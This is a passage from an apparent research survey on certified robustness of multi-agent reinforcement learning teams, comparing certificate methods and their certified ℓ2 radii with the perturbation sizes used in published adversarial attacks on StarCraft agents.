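| Vote over noisy observations | Each agent's action at one step | $\ell_2$ limit for each agent | Agents act by vote, and every agent passes the test | 4, with further experiments on 10 |
| Tree search | Lowest return of an episode | $\ell_2$ limit for each agent at each step | Replayable simulator with predictable results, and no third action wins a vote | 4, with further experiments on 10 |
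| Policy smoothing | Average return | Total $\ell_2$ limit for the episode | The agent adds noise to every new observation | 1 |
| CAMP | Average return | Total $\ell_2$ limit for the episode | As for policy smoothing, with discrete actions | 1 |
| Risk-sensitive certificate | Exponential utility of the return | Total $\ell_p$ limit for the episode | Only the first observation is perturbed | 1 |
| Message ensemble | An action that clean messages support, and the lowest return | Any change to a minority of messages | Accurate own history, enough votes at every step, and fixed policies for the other agents | 10 |

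Zhu and colleagues' bound on a team's safety cost also covers several compromised agents, but its value depends on constants they did not estimate for their trained teams.

The return certificates for teams cover much smaller perturbations than those in the attack experiments. The table compares the perturbations by the $\ell_2$ size of the change to one agent's input at one step.

| Certificate or attack | Size as reported | $\ell_2$ size |
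|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Checkers and Switch | 0.012 to 0.038 in $\ell_2$ | 0.012 to 0.038 |
| Chen and colleagues, large StarCraft teams | Largest change to a feature 0.12 to 0.19 | At least 0.12 |
| Zhou and Liu, 2s3z | At most 0.1 per feature | Up to 0.98 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2s3z | Average $\ell_1$ size of 8.3 | About 0.85 to 4.0 |
| False messages in *Finding the Weakest Link* | At most 1 in $\ell_2$ | Up to 1 |

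An $\ell_2$ perturbation is at least as large as its largest change to a single feature, so even the smallest value for Chen and colleagues' attack is three times the largest certified radius. Zhou and Liu's limit allows perturbations about 26 times that radius. If the radius of 0.038 applied to a StarCraft unit with 96 features, it would cover a change of only 0.004 in every feature at once.

These ratios are only a rough guide, because the games differ in how many features the agents observe and how those features are scaled. A change of 0.04 could matter more or less in Switch than in StarCraft. Another difference is that the certificates cover smoothed teams, while the attacks targeted ordinary ones. A direct comparison would require certifying a smoothed StarCraft team and then attacking it with perturbations just beyond its certified radius.
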